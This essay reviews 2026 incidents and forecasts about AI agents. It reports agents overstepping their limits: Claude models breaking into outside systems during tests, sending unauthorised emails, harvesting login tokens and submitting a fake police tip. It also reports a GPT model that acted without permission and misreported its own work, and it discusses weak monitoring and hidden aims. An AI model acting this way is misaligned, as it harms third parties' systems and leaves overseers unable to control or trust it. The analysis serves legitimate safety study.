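Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the models didn't technically escape, because somebody had left internet access on by mistake. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to a critic whose list appears in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,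 the company later backed away from this explanation.

The misconfiguration explains how the models got online, but not why they attacked what they found there. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic itself diagnosed two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

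A fourth case, which Anthropic found later, shows how much the software around a model can affect its behaviour. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete. It tried to quit eight times and couldn't. It then looked for other ways to finish, came across an outside organisation's machine, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke in. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. A model determined to reach its goal wouldn't have tried to quit eight times, so at least some of its persistence came from the loop that kept it running.

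Small versions of instrumental goals have also appeared in ordinary use. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and aggressively collected login tokens. Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted this, since access to more accounts helps with almost any task. But Anthropic attributed the behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish its assignment and thought that prompting could correct it, whereas prompting would not correct a fixed aim of the model's own. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* reports that the company also found no sign that Opus 4.6 was pursuing consistent hidden objectives.

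In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out sample interactions with web pages. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that the model found a page about an unsolved murder, filled in the form with a made-up tip and sent it to the police. The message ended up as spam. The instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms, so carelessness seems a better explanation than any interest in the case.

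GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI cancelled its release in September, and thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the reasons from the Wall Street Journal. The model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. A false report of success could simply be a way to get a good rating, but it also makes the model's own account weaker evidence of its aims. OpenAI has new monitoring tools that should help it "understand what the model's actual goals are", but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cautions that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect those goals.

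Overzealousness explains these incidents better than the models having goals of their own. Hugging Face's systems were compromised either way, and regulators can act without settling the question. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The EU's AI Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

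### METR's reason for calling the risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. It gave several separate reasons, including that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment would probably have been noticed.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July. This was their best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, and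 they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, its record is a poor guide to the next model. Claude Fable 5.2 came out four months after the period that METR assessed. A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI systems that speed up AI research. It again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

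### Who should make the decisions

In the summer's incidents, agents took more freedom than people had given them. In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued about how much freedom agents should have.

Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, while Axios stood by its report.

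Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. On 30 November Altman wrote that "we must ensure that people remain in control of the future", in a post that RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reproduces. He called for limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people, and said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

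Part of the dispute comes from confusing a forecast with a recommendation, since someone can expect people to hand over power to AI and still think they shouldn't. Amodei mainly distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions every minute, but its owner chooses the destination and the law sets the speed limit. The distinction is harder to apply to an agent that chooses a company's research priorities or drafts a government's budget, because those tasks also determine what other people will do.

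### How the forecasts did

Karnofsky wrote that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", and he was right about the first general systems to reach the public, which answered questions and left any action to their users. He was also right that the same calculation could serve a tool or an agent, since GPT-6 Astra can answer a question in ChatGPT or run a Dot. He was wrong if he meant that the default would last, because the leading companies now compete to sell agents. His own work has also turned to agents, and he co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the danger of "misaligned autonomous actions" by the company's models.

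Gwern, who expected agents to win out over tools, better predicted the direction of development. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum discussion, one participant already thought Gwern was winning because developers were rushing to turn text generators into agents to make money. In its September report, OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, which is the bottleneck Gwern derived from Amdahl's law. He was less accurate about where intelligence would come from. Language models became broadly capable by predicting text, before they could take many kinds of action, although reinforcement learning has since added a great deal. People have also not yet become useless partners, as in his chess example, at least in AI research, where agents still need humans to correct them and supply most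 of the ideas.

Drexler expected services with limited tasks, and much of the work given to agents does consist of limited tasks. Dots also pass different jobs to different models to save computing power, somewhat like his collection of services. People still do most of the high-level planning at OpenAI, as he expected. But the models are far more general than the translation and cell-modelling services he described, and OpenAI advertises Dots as "built to handle everything".

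His safety argument was that a system with a limited task gains nothing from plans that go beyond it. The September incident exposes a gap in this argument, because a narrow goal limits what a system tries to achieve but not how it does so. The research model's task was only to find out about one person, and there is no sign that it pursued any other goal afterwards, but it still left its permitted environment to do the task.

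Understanding a request is not enough to make a system stay within its limits. In a story that Nate Soares told in 2017, a machine ordered to fill a cauldron goes to disastrous lengths because nobody can specify the goal properly. A participant in the 2023 forum discussion replied that a robot running a language model would probably just fill the cauldron, without flooding the room or killing anyone, and would stop if asked. The participant was right that language models understand what such a request means. The agents of 2026 mostly understood their tasks too, but several went to extreme lengths anyway.

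Companies gave their models browsers, email accounts and long assignments because customers pay for finished work, so none of this shows that intelligence turns into agency by itself. A market full of agents is good evidence for Gwern's economic argument, but weaker evidence for his claim that agents are more intelligent, because no company has trained a pure predictor such as Scientist AI on the same scale for comparison. OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled model show that commercial pressure doesn't decide everything.

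Many of the recorded incidents happened in tests where developers had switched off some safeguards, so they may make everyday products look worse than they are. But the record contains only what companies noticed and disclosed, so it would miss a model that was good at hiding an aim. There is also no reliable rate of incidents. California is suing OpenAI over what its attorney general says were 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Calculating a rate would also require the number of agent sessions. Eighty incidents would be one in 12,500 if there were a million sessions but one in 125 if there were ten thousand, and those rates would call for very different responses.
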